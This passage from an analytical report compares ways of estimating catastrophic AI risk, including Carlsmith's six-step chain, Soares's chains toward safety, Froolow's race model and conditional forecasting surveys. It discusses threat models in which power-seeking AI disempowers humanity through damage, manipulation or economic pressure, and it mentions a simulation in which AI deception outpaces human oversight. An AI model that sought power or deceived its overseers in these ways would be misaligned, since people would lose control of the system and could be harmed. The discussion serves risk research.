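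## How much does the form of the model change an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI?

Forecasters usually estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by dividing the route to it into steps, judging the probability of each step, and multiplying. They do this because trends in AI progress don't directly measure the risk, and there are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from. The result depends on the probabilities they choose and on whether they assume that catastrophe or safety requires many things to happen.

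### Six steps to catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known estimate of this kind. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. These systems would outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and would make plans with a realistic understanding of how to gain and keep control.

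| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
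| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication is valid even if the steps are related:

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_6\mid A_1,\dots,A_5).$$

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the total of about 5 per cent as very tentative. Low and high probabilities for the steps gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the steps. The first step looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. If it were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the original total would rise to 7.9 per cent.

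Carlsmith describes the total as a lower bound, because AI could take power even if some of the six steps didn't happen. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or release one by accident. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Turning the chain round

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was far too low. Soares then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who want to sound reasonably unsure give each step a probability near 50 per cent. Six such steps multiply to 1.6 per cent and three to 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per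 cent, and its total is also about 5 per cent. Soares used different probabilities for the same steps and got 69 per cent with six steps and 77 per cent with three.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave a 95 per cent chance of safety. This version had the same structure, because safety still needed only one of the six steps to fail. Soares wanted a chain in which safety, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions all being met, and gave an example. Humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and a research community works on it competently. A person trying to sound reasonable might put these at 50, 75 and 60 per cent, though these were not Soares's own figures. The chance of survival is then 22.5 per cent and the risk of catastrophe 77.5 per cent.

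Carlsmith replied that this result depends mainly on whether humanity really needs all three. The full calculation is

$$P(\text{survival})=0.225\,a+0.775\,b,$$

where $a$ is the chance of survival if all three requirements are met and $b$ is the chance if at least one is missing. The example sets $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0. If humanity would muddle through half the time with something missing, the chance of survival rises from 22.5 to 61 per cent.

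Carlsmith's chain makes the matching assumption that humanity is safe if any of the six steps fails. Carlsmith thinks there are few exceptions, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes most of the steps. Participants in a later workshop on the argument were less sure that a takeover had to include the step with a trillion dollars of damage. They thought AI might gain control through legal purchases, manipulation and economic pressure, without causing a disaster first.

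### When each chain is fair

Some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a person who wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning during a shark attack. With AI, much depends on how many chances people would get to stop a dangerous system and how many developers could release one.

Suppose a dangerous system has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 30 per cent of the time. A chain to catastrophe is the natural way to calculate the risk, which is 2.7 per cent. Suppose instead that ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody can stop. A chain to safety is then the natural form, because safety requires all ten to avoid releasing such a system. The chance of that is 60 per cent, so the risk is 40 per cent.

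Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which of these situations is more realistic. Carlsmith expects that if AI improves fairly gradually, smaller failures will come first and lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents made some countries build fewer reactors. Soares expects few warnings, because an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. Soares also thinks governments wasted the warning they got from covid-19, and expects them to waste any warning they get about AI.

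Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but thought that an AI disaster that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares agreed that it might, but thought such a disaster unlikely because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to cause it but too weak to do worse. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether there will be a long period in which AI can do great but limited harm.

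### Steps that move together

Both kinds of chain mislead when a hidden cause affects several steps and the forecaster treats the steps as separate. Suppose the world is equally likely to be good or bad at handling new technology. If it is bad at it, each of six steps to catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is good at it, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step has a 50 per cent chance overall, so a careless forecaster multiplies six halves and gets 1.6 per cent. The correct figure is

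$$\tfrac12(0.9)^6+\tfrac12(0.1)^6\approx 0.27,$$

or 17 times as much. If the six steps were requirements for safety, the same correction would raise the chance of survival from 1.6 to 27 per cent. Overlooking this kind of dependence makes a chain to catastrophe too optimistic and a chain to safety too pessimistic.

Carlsmith considered changing step 5 for this reason. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it can probably do much worse. Raising that step's probability from 40 to 80 per cent would double the total to about 10 per cent.

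Soares, writing as So8res (2022), discussed the same problem in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, but for a chain of events leading to safety. The post lists more than a dozen things that have to go right. For instance, a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90 per cent, but accepted that a world able to solve one of these problems would be more likely to solve the others. Some solutions would also make others unnecessary. The chance of survival can't fall below the chance that humanity will prove much more competent than Soares expects, however long the list grows.

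Estimating a conditional probability is also hard because one number can cover several very different worlds. If step 3 is true, safe AI is hard to build, but some developers may have built it anyway. The estimate for step 4 then has to cover worlds where safe AI defends people against dangerous AI, worlds where governments have reacted strongly to early warnings, and worlds where dangerous AI improves too quickly for anyone to respond. The workshop participants found that they would have to estimate the chance of severe damage in each kind of world and combine the results. Carlsmith's 65 per cent is in effect an average over these cases.

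### Lower and upper bounds

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive: technical obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, society prevents it from becoming that powerful, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent.

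This chain has the same logical form as Carlsmith's, because one success is enough for survival, but its estimate is likely to be wrong in the opposite direction. The philosopher Dung, in a commentary on the paper, notes that leaving out a route to catastrophe makes an estimate too low, while leaving out a way to survive makes it too high. Dung's example of a neglected way to survive is a world where many superhuman AI systems that people do not control keep one another from taking over.

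Dung recommends estimating a lower bound from the routes to catastrophe and an upper bound from the ways to survive. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. This check is useful but easy to pass, since almost any opinion fits between 5 and 66 per cent. The bounds are also only as reliable as the conditional probabilities used to calculate them. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns more generally about the limits of "linear" models of risk.

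### A race between outcomes

A simple chain does not represent when things happen. In 2023 Froolow, a pseudonymous modeller with experience in health economics, tested how much this omission matters. Froolow thought writers on AI risk spent too much effort on the numbers in Carlsmith's argument and too little on its structure.

Froolow compared the chain to a single runner who has to clear a row of hurdles, and then added competitors. An AI catastrophe has to clear Carlsmith's hurdles, and each stage takes time. Meanwhile, researchers may solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship may come first. The risk is

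$$P(\text{AI catastrophe})=p\times P(T_C<T_A\text{ and }T_C<T_O),$$

where $p$ is the chance of clearing all the hurdles and $T_C$, $T_A$ and $T_O$ are the dates of the AI catastrophe, the solution to alignment and the other disaster.

The inputs came from a survey of the AI risk community that Froolow ran in 2022. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was worded, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved before the catastrophe. Anyone who used only the medians would miss this possibility, because the solution would always come a few years too late.

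The spread matters because the solution can come first even if its median date is later. As a toy example, suppose the two dates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the solution's date is centred on 2060 and the other on 2055, the solution comes first 41 per cent of the time.

Froolow simulated the race thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from the survey answers but keeping each step's probability fixed at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. Every run assumed that AI would be invented before 2070. With a fixed order of events, the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8 per cent. When the order could vary, the risk fell to 6.7 per cent, so something else came first in about a third of the runs that would have ended in an AI catastrophe.

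A fair part of that third shifted to war, dictatorship and other disasters, so the overall risk of disaster fell by less. The effect also depends on timing. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, since researchers had longer to solve alignment. If AI arrives around 2030, as several forecasts in the last section suggest, there is less time for the order to change, and the reduction would probably be smaller than a third.

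The model's main limitation is its assumption that researchers solve alignment in one step, after which the risk is zero. They might instead make AI only partly safe, or find a method that works for one generation of systems and fails for the next. In a variant where a reliable test for misalignment could also prevent disaster, the risk fell considerably further. Froolow also notes that money or expertise might limit progress on alignment more than time does, and that some survey questions were ambiguous. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they judged Carlsmith's steps, in which case the model counts that possibility twice.

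The estimates so far use different conditions, so the fairest comparisons are between rows with the same source of numbers.

| Structure | Source of the numbers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps to catastrophe | Carlsmith | 5% |
| Three steps to catastrophe | Carlsmith | 5% |
| Six steps to catastrophe | Soares | 69% |
| Three steps to catastrophe | Soares | 77% |
| Three requirements for safety | Soares's illustration | 78% |
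| Events in a fixed order | Froolow's survey | 9.8% |
| Race between outcomes | Froolow's survey | 6.7% |

When the source of the numbers stays the same, changing the structure alters the risk by at most about a third. Replacing Carlsmith's numbers with Soares's raises it more than tenfold. Structure could still matter more than this suggests, because people's numbers partly reflect the structure they have in mind. Soares gives 90 and 95 per cent to the two steps that Carlsmith puts at 40 per cent each, largely because Soares thinks that catastrophe is what happens unless many things go right. A better test would be to have the same people give probabilities for a chain of steps leading to catastrophe and, separately, for a chain leading to safety, and then compare the overall risk each implies.

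### Linking the arguments in one model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to show how the main disputes about AI risk fit together. It extended a map of hypotheses about alignment that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 into a much larger diagram. The boxes in the diagram represent cruxes and other uncertain quantities. As in the Bayes net behind The Uncertain Future, an arrow shows that one quantity bears on another, though not necessarily that it causes the other. People can follow the arrows to trace a disagreement about the final risk to its source.

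For example, whether advanced AI pursues its own goals affects how likely it is to try to improve itself. That affects the chance of a fast takeoff, which affects the chance that one system gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The project planned to put numbers into the diagram later. In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published a smaller model that does compute a probability. It has about 150 components and is built around Carlsmith's six steps. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' overall estimates had a median of about 9 per cent but varied enormously.

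Martin, Chrisman and Englander also used the model to explain a puzzle. Froolow had argued in another essay that the risk falls when one replaces each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range. It seems odd that knowing less should make the world safer. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, and a forecaster considers both values equally likely. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their mean is 25 per cent, the same as multiplying 50 per cent by 50 per cent. In general,

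$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\operatorname{cov}(x,y),$$

so uncertainty leaves the mean alone unless the errors in the two steps are related. When the three modellers widened the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers, the median risk fell from 5 to about 0.75 per cent while the mean hardly changed. In a chain to safety, the same widening would make the median risk rise. The mean is the right figure for most decisions, so the apparent change is an illusion in both cases. Related errors would change the mean as well, but the model has no term for them.

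The model also includes rival arguments, in the form of considerations that do not depend on Carlsmith's steps. Some make catastrophe seem more likely, such as the fact that humans came to dominate other species through intelligence, since more intelligent AI might do the same to humans. Others make it seem less likely. For example, many earlier predictions of disaster were wrong, perhaps because forecasters underestimated how hard people would work to avoid a danger they had been warned about. The user judges how strongly each consideration supports the risk and chooses how much weight to give it relative to Carlsmith's chain of steps.

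A weighted average still leaves the arguments separate. The three modellers thought it practically impossible to merge a step-by-step argument more deeply with a comparison to past predictions. Different arguments for AI risk also start from incompatible concepts. Counting the arguments would not help, because many of them share assumptions.

Even forecasts of when AI will arrive are hard to reuse, because most concern AI that matches people on a range of tests, whereas Carlsmith's first step requires AI that makes plans and understands power. The model also has no chain of steps that leads to safety. Its builders thought the right form depends on the threat and suggested running both forms side by side, but the published version includes only Carlsmith's.

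### One mathematical model or many cruxes

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes the economist's complaint in a 2023 podcast that two decades of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how AI would end the world. Cowen wanted more than a chain of judgements. He said that there are many models for covid-19 and climate change, and that people can examine their assumptions and test them against data.

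One reader replied that nobody could have made such a model ten million years ago to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Another built a small simulation in which AI alignment first improves, then rapidly worsens once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. According to that reader, Cowen thought the simulation was cool but not evidence.

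The sloth objection is strong against demands to model the whole route from AI to extinction, but weaker against demands to model parts of it. A third reader offered $300 for equations that would show when self-improving AI takes off and when it fizzles out. The feedback models in the last section are equations of that kind, and at least some data supports them. There are no comparable equations for how governments would react to a warning. A member of MTAIR pointed out that Covid models had a similar weakness, because they could calculate how the virus would spread much better than how the public would respond.

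*The Crux List* (Mowshowitz, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a single model, even a good one, could settle the dispute. It collects well over a hundred questions whose answers could change someone's estimate of the risk, such as whether greater intelligence brings much greater power and how long governments would be willing to shut down the internet to stop a rogue system. The list did not shrink to a few core questions, and Mowshowitz concluded that there is no compact central disagreement.

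A table of cases needs a dimension only for each question that affects which model to use. Many questions affect only the numbers in a model, and leaving them out matters because a table covering a hundred yes-or-no questions would have about $10^{30}$ cells. The dispute between Carlsmith and Soares suggests two questions to include: whether progress is gradual enough to give useful warnings, and whether others could contain a dangerous system.

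| | Others can contain a dangerous AI system | One dangerous AI system is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual and gives warnings | Carlsmith's chain to catastrophe | Froolow's race between catastrophe and alignment |
| Progress is sudden and gives no warning | No adequate model | Soares's chain to safety |

In the top right cell, the danger lasts until somebody solves alignment, so the order of events matters especially. The gap at the bottom left is close to Dung's example, in which many powerful AI systems appear and keep one another in check. The risk there depends on how those systems would compete, bargain and form alliances, and none of the three models represents these interactions.

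This table would only partly satisfy Cowen. Critics could see each model's assumptions and argue about them, but the models would still consist mostly of personal judgements that nobody has tested against data. The table is more useful for the problem Mowshowitz describes. Carlsmith and Soares could accept the same table, disagree about which cell is most likely, and know what evidence would be relevant to that disagreement.

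People would still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives step 6 a probability of 95 per cent with very little argument, but Mowshowitz mentions an online discussion of 20 imagined futures in which people disagreed strongly about most of them. Mowshowitz would rather ask how good or bad each future is than whether it is a catastrophe. That would suit a table of cases, because the model in each cell could describe what happens to people and leave readers to judge how bad it is.

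## Should each case be given a probability, and how are the cases combined?

To turn a table of cases into one forecast, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of the outcome in that case, then adds up the results:

$$P(Y)=\sum_i P(C_i)\,P(Y\mid C_i).$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $C_i$ is a case, and $P(Y\mid C_i)$ comes from the model for that case. The rule is correct if exactly one case will come true. For a quantity such as economic growth, weighting the average in each case the same way gives the overall average.

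### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of some drastic outcome. It depends on whether AI progress continues and whether there is strong feedback, meaning that automated research greatly speeds up further research. The forecaster gives continued progress a 70 per cent chance, and strong feedback a 40 per cent chance if progress continues and a 10 per cent chance if it stalls. The forecaster has no model for the case in which feedback is strong but progress stalls anyway, perhaps for lack of chips.

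| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of the outcome | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues, strong feedback | 28% | 50% | 14.0 points |
| Progress continues, weak feedback | 42% | 10% | 4.2 points |
| Progress stalls, weak feedback | 27% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Progress stalls, strong feedback | 3% | Unknown | 0 to 3 points |

The total lies between 18.5 and 21.5 per cent. The width of that range is simply the probability of the gap.

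Strong feedback has an overall chance of 31 per cent in this example (28 plus 3). If the forecaster keeps that figure but treats the two assumptions as independent, feedback is 31 per cent likely whether or not progress continues, and the total lies between 15.9 and 25.2 per cent. The bottom of the range falls because the probability of the most dangerous case, with both progress and feedback, drops from 28 to 21.7 per cent. The range becomes three times as wide because the gap's probability rises from 3 to 9.3 per cent.

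People who give each assumption a single probability and multiply them are treating the assumptions as independent, often without having decided to. This can both understate the danger in the cases that have models and overstate the total probability of the cases that don't.

### Letting evidence set the weights

Statisticians use the same sum in Bayesian model averaging, but they calculate the weights from data. If $D$ is the data and $M_i$ a model, the weight is

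$$P(M_i\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(D\mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}.$$

A model gains weight when it assigned a high probability to what then happened. In the first version of the example, suppose new evidence is three times as likely under strong feedback as under weak feedback. The probability of the case with both progress and strong feedback rises from 28 to 52 per cent, and the total moves to between 29 and 34 per cent.

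The calculation is harder for AI than it looks from the formula. A case without a model gives no probability for the evidence, so the forecaster had to guess that the factor of three applied to the gap as well. The models may also predict nearly the same thing for the years already observed, as strong and weak feedback do for the acceleration of 2026, in which case the weights stay close to the forecaster's initial values. The weights also always add up to 100 per cent across the listed models, which leaves no probability for a model that nobody has thought of. A table of cases can reserve some probability for a gap, but only if somebody has listed that case.

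### Asking for conditional forecasts

Where no good model exists, forecasters can ask people what they would expect if a condition held. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collects such answers in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example in which the condition is that Microsoft's search engine Bing reaches a 5 per cent market share by March 2024, and the outcome is that Alphabet, Google's owner, is worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. The site's forecasters gave the outcome a 56 per cent chance if Bing reached that share and 44 per cent if it didn't. If Bing had a 10 per cent chance of reaching it, the overall forecast should have been about 45 per cent.

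Once a condition is resolved, Metaculus scores only the forecasts for the branch that came true, since nobody can observe the other. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about unlikely cases for years without it affecting their score. Building a useful record takes many questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, a tournament that closed at the end of 2024, posted about 60 conditional questions over 14 months.

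A pair connects only two questions. *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* presents a separate Metaculus app for mapping the relationships among many forecasts, so a planner can see how the chances of reaching a goal depend on more developments than anyone can keep in mind.

People who forecast the branches separately can easily contradict themselves, for instance by giving an overall forecast that doesn't lie between their forecasts for the two branches. The AI forecasting service described in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. If the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition has little bearing on the outcome and can be left out of a table of cases.

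### Finding the conditions that matter

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, looked for conditions that would change people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

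Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would substantially shift this estimate. The researchers call the results trees because an event could depend on an earlier one. For a dependent event, the 10 per cent could be its chance if the earlier event happened.

They turned the events into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have seriously curtailed people's rights or access to services. Freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year would count, as would keeping at least 5 per cent of adults of voting age out of a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much their estimate of the probability of extinction would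 change if it did or didn't happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on both the size of the change and the chance of seeing it. A simple version is the expected change in the forecast:

$$V=P(C)\,\bigl|P(Y\mid C)-P(Y)\bigr|+P(\neg C)\,\bigl|P(Y\mid\neg C)-P(Y)\bigr|,$$

where $\neg C$ means that the event doesn't happen. Take someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent. An event with a 1 per cent chance that would raise it to 30 per cent has a value of 0.5 points. An event with a 30 per cent chance that would raise it to only 12 per cent has a value of 4.2 points, because learning that it had not happened would also be informative.

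McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. They scored each question as a percentage of the highest possible value. These are the five highest-scoring questions from each set.

| From the interviews | Score | From forecasting sites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | A project to align superhuman AI succeeds | 0.28% |
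| AI systems curtail many people's rights or access | 3.55% | A well-known bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This comparison favours the interview questions, because the popular questions became popular for reasons other than their bearing on extinction. It also rests on quick judgements by eight people about very small probabilities, and the scores measure how far they expect to change their minds, which may differ from how far they will. Even the best question scored only 6 per cent of the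 maximum, so these superforecasters did not expect any single event to settle whether the future was safe.

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts, most of whom were much more worried, also gave weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had aligned their systems. The two groups would therefore choose different dimensions for a table of cases. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends using someone else's breakdown of the problem with one's own probabilities, on the grounds that people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build one.

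The public can now answer some of the questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs four of the most informative indicators with the extinction question. The series runs until 2100, so the answers about the indicators will be known long before anyone can score the conditional forecasts of extinction.

### Do experts agree about what happens in each case?

A table of cases would be most useful if experts disagreed about which case was likely but agreed about what would follow from each. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the dispute over AI and economic growth is like this: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

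In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this by describing three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asking how the American economy would fare under each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

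In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open how widely people would use it.

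On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14 per cent. Their median forecasts for yearly growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5 per cent, the same as the median forecast when the researchers did not specify a scenario. A weighted average of medians need not equal the overall median, but the economists as a group were evidently consistent.

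The other groups thought substantial AI progress about as likely as the economists did. The figure for AI experts in the first column comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey. The last column shows the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth in 2025–2029 if rapid | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid | Range for 2045–2049 |
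|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Growth of 5.3 per cent would double the economy in 13 years and 3.5 per cent would do so in 20, so economists and AI experts differ considerably about what rapid progress would do. To measure how much of the spread comes from the choice of scenario, Karger and colleagues used a standard identity:

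$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid C)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid C]\bigr).$$

The first term is the average spread left inside the cases, and the second is the spread between the cases' averages. They divided each term again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. The shares for the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are:

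| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about what follows from a given level of progress therefore accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about how much progress there will be. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so going from 6.7 to 20 per cent raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their median growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differ far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

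Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7 per cent of the spread in the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, and disagreement between scenarios accounts for 0.2 per cent.

These results count against Cunningham's claim, but less decisively than the ratio suggests. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those will happen as disagreement about economics. A rough estimate from the published medians is that this accounts for only about one of the 16 points. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, although Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

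The choice of respondents probably matters more. Few of them expect growth of 10 or 30 per cent, as some technologists do, and the researchers capped the distributions at 10 per cent to stop extreme answers from dominating. The researchers also suspect that showing historical data beside each question pulled answers towards past growth rates.

Most importantly, the survey did not specify adoption. Economists who explained why powerful AI would raise growth only modestly most often said that new technologies take decades to spread. Adoption is a separate dimension in this report's opening table, and if the survey had specified it too, some of the disagreement about consequences would have become disagreement about which case will hold.

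The same is true of individual arguments. Moll and Imas accept the technologists' case if it specifies only AI's abilities, but reject it if it also specifies fast diffusion and heavy spending on what machines make. More detailed cases would leave experts less to disagree about within each one, but would require a larger table.

### Why argument has not settled the weights

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They had to explain their reasoning and read one another's arguments, and they could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers.

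Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts gave for the world economy growing by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5 per cent and ended at 2.5 per cent, while the median AI expert started and ended at 25 per cent, so the gap between them widened from fivefold to tenfold.

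The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, of 22 generalist forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The participants spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so reasonable people should not change their beliefs much. Its author, a sceptic about explosive growth, uses Jones and Tonetti's model as an example. The model shows what each set of assumptions implies for growth, but it gives readers no reason to prefer one set. Readers are left with their starting beliefs, which the author thinks come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

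Bayes' rule shows how this could happen even if both people respond correctly to the evidence. Evidence that is twice as likely in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that isn't would raise a forecast of 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a forecast of 25 per cent to 40 per cent.

The explanation is plausible, but the tournament question was about overall growth, so the answers cannot show whether the two sides disagreed about how capable AI would become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To find out, organisers would have to ask both groups for the probability of each case and a forecast within it, as Karger and colleagues did, and would also have to recruit enough people with extreme views.

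Separating the scenario probabilities from the conditional forecasts also lets a forecaster update one without redoing the other. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of another panel, surveyed in February 2026, which gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts. If the economists doubled their own probability of rapid progress to 28 per cent and kept their conditional forecasts, expected growth would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.6 per cent. Such an update may well be due, because their survey closed nine months before METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic.

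Individual answers were less consistent than the medians. Each economist gave a range for growth overall and another for growth in the rapid scenario. For 11 to 21 per cent of them, depending on the question, the curves fitted to the two ranges could not both be right. For example, if rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance and growth would then have a standard deviation of 4 points, that scenario alone contributes $0.2\times4^2=3.2$ to the overall variance. The overall standard deviation therefore cannot be 1.5, which would mean a variance of only 2.25. Karger and colleagues dropped the inconsistent answers from this analysis, noting that some of the inconsistencies may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' beliefs.

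They also warn against treating the pooled distribution as the best forecast. Adding up one person's cases follows from logic, but averaging several people's distributions is a choice, and the average can be badly calibrated even if every person is well calibrated. For their main results, they took the median of each percentile instead.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast does not measure the effect of making its condition come true. Metaculus forecasts gave Alphabet a higher chance of losing value if Bing gained users. This may be because Bing would take Google's customers, or because a new technology would hurt Google and help Bing. Metaculus tells people who propose conditional pairs that either kind of connection is suitable.

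The difference can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. In another invented example, governments are more likely to sign an AI safety treaty after severe warnings.

| | Severe warnings (30% likely) | Few or no warnings (70% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without one | 30% | 2% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both columns. Yet the risk is 16 per cent in worlds with a treaty and 4 per cent in worlds without one, because governments mostly sign when the danger is already high. Someone who mistook these conditional forecasts for the treaty's effect would oppose it. The risk would be 6.7 per cent if governments always signed, whatever the warnings, and 10.4 per cent if they never signed.

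Karger and colleagues come close to this mistake. Economists expect 55 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 59.2 per cent after slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people. In their summary, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. But they add in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure AI's effect alone. For instance, a government that lets companies build quickly might also do less to keep people in work.

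This does not affect the rule for combining cases, which needs only conditional probabilities, but it matters when somebody uses the table to choose a policy. FutureSearch has a separate tool that estimates what would happen if the user intervened on a condition they control.

### The case against probabilities

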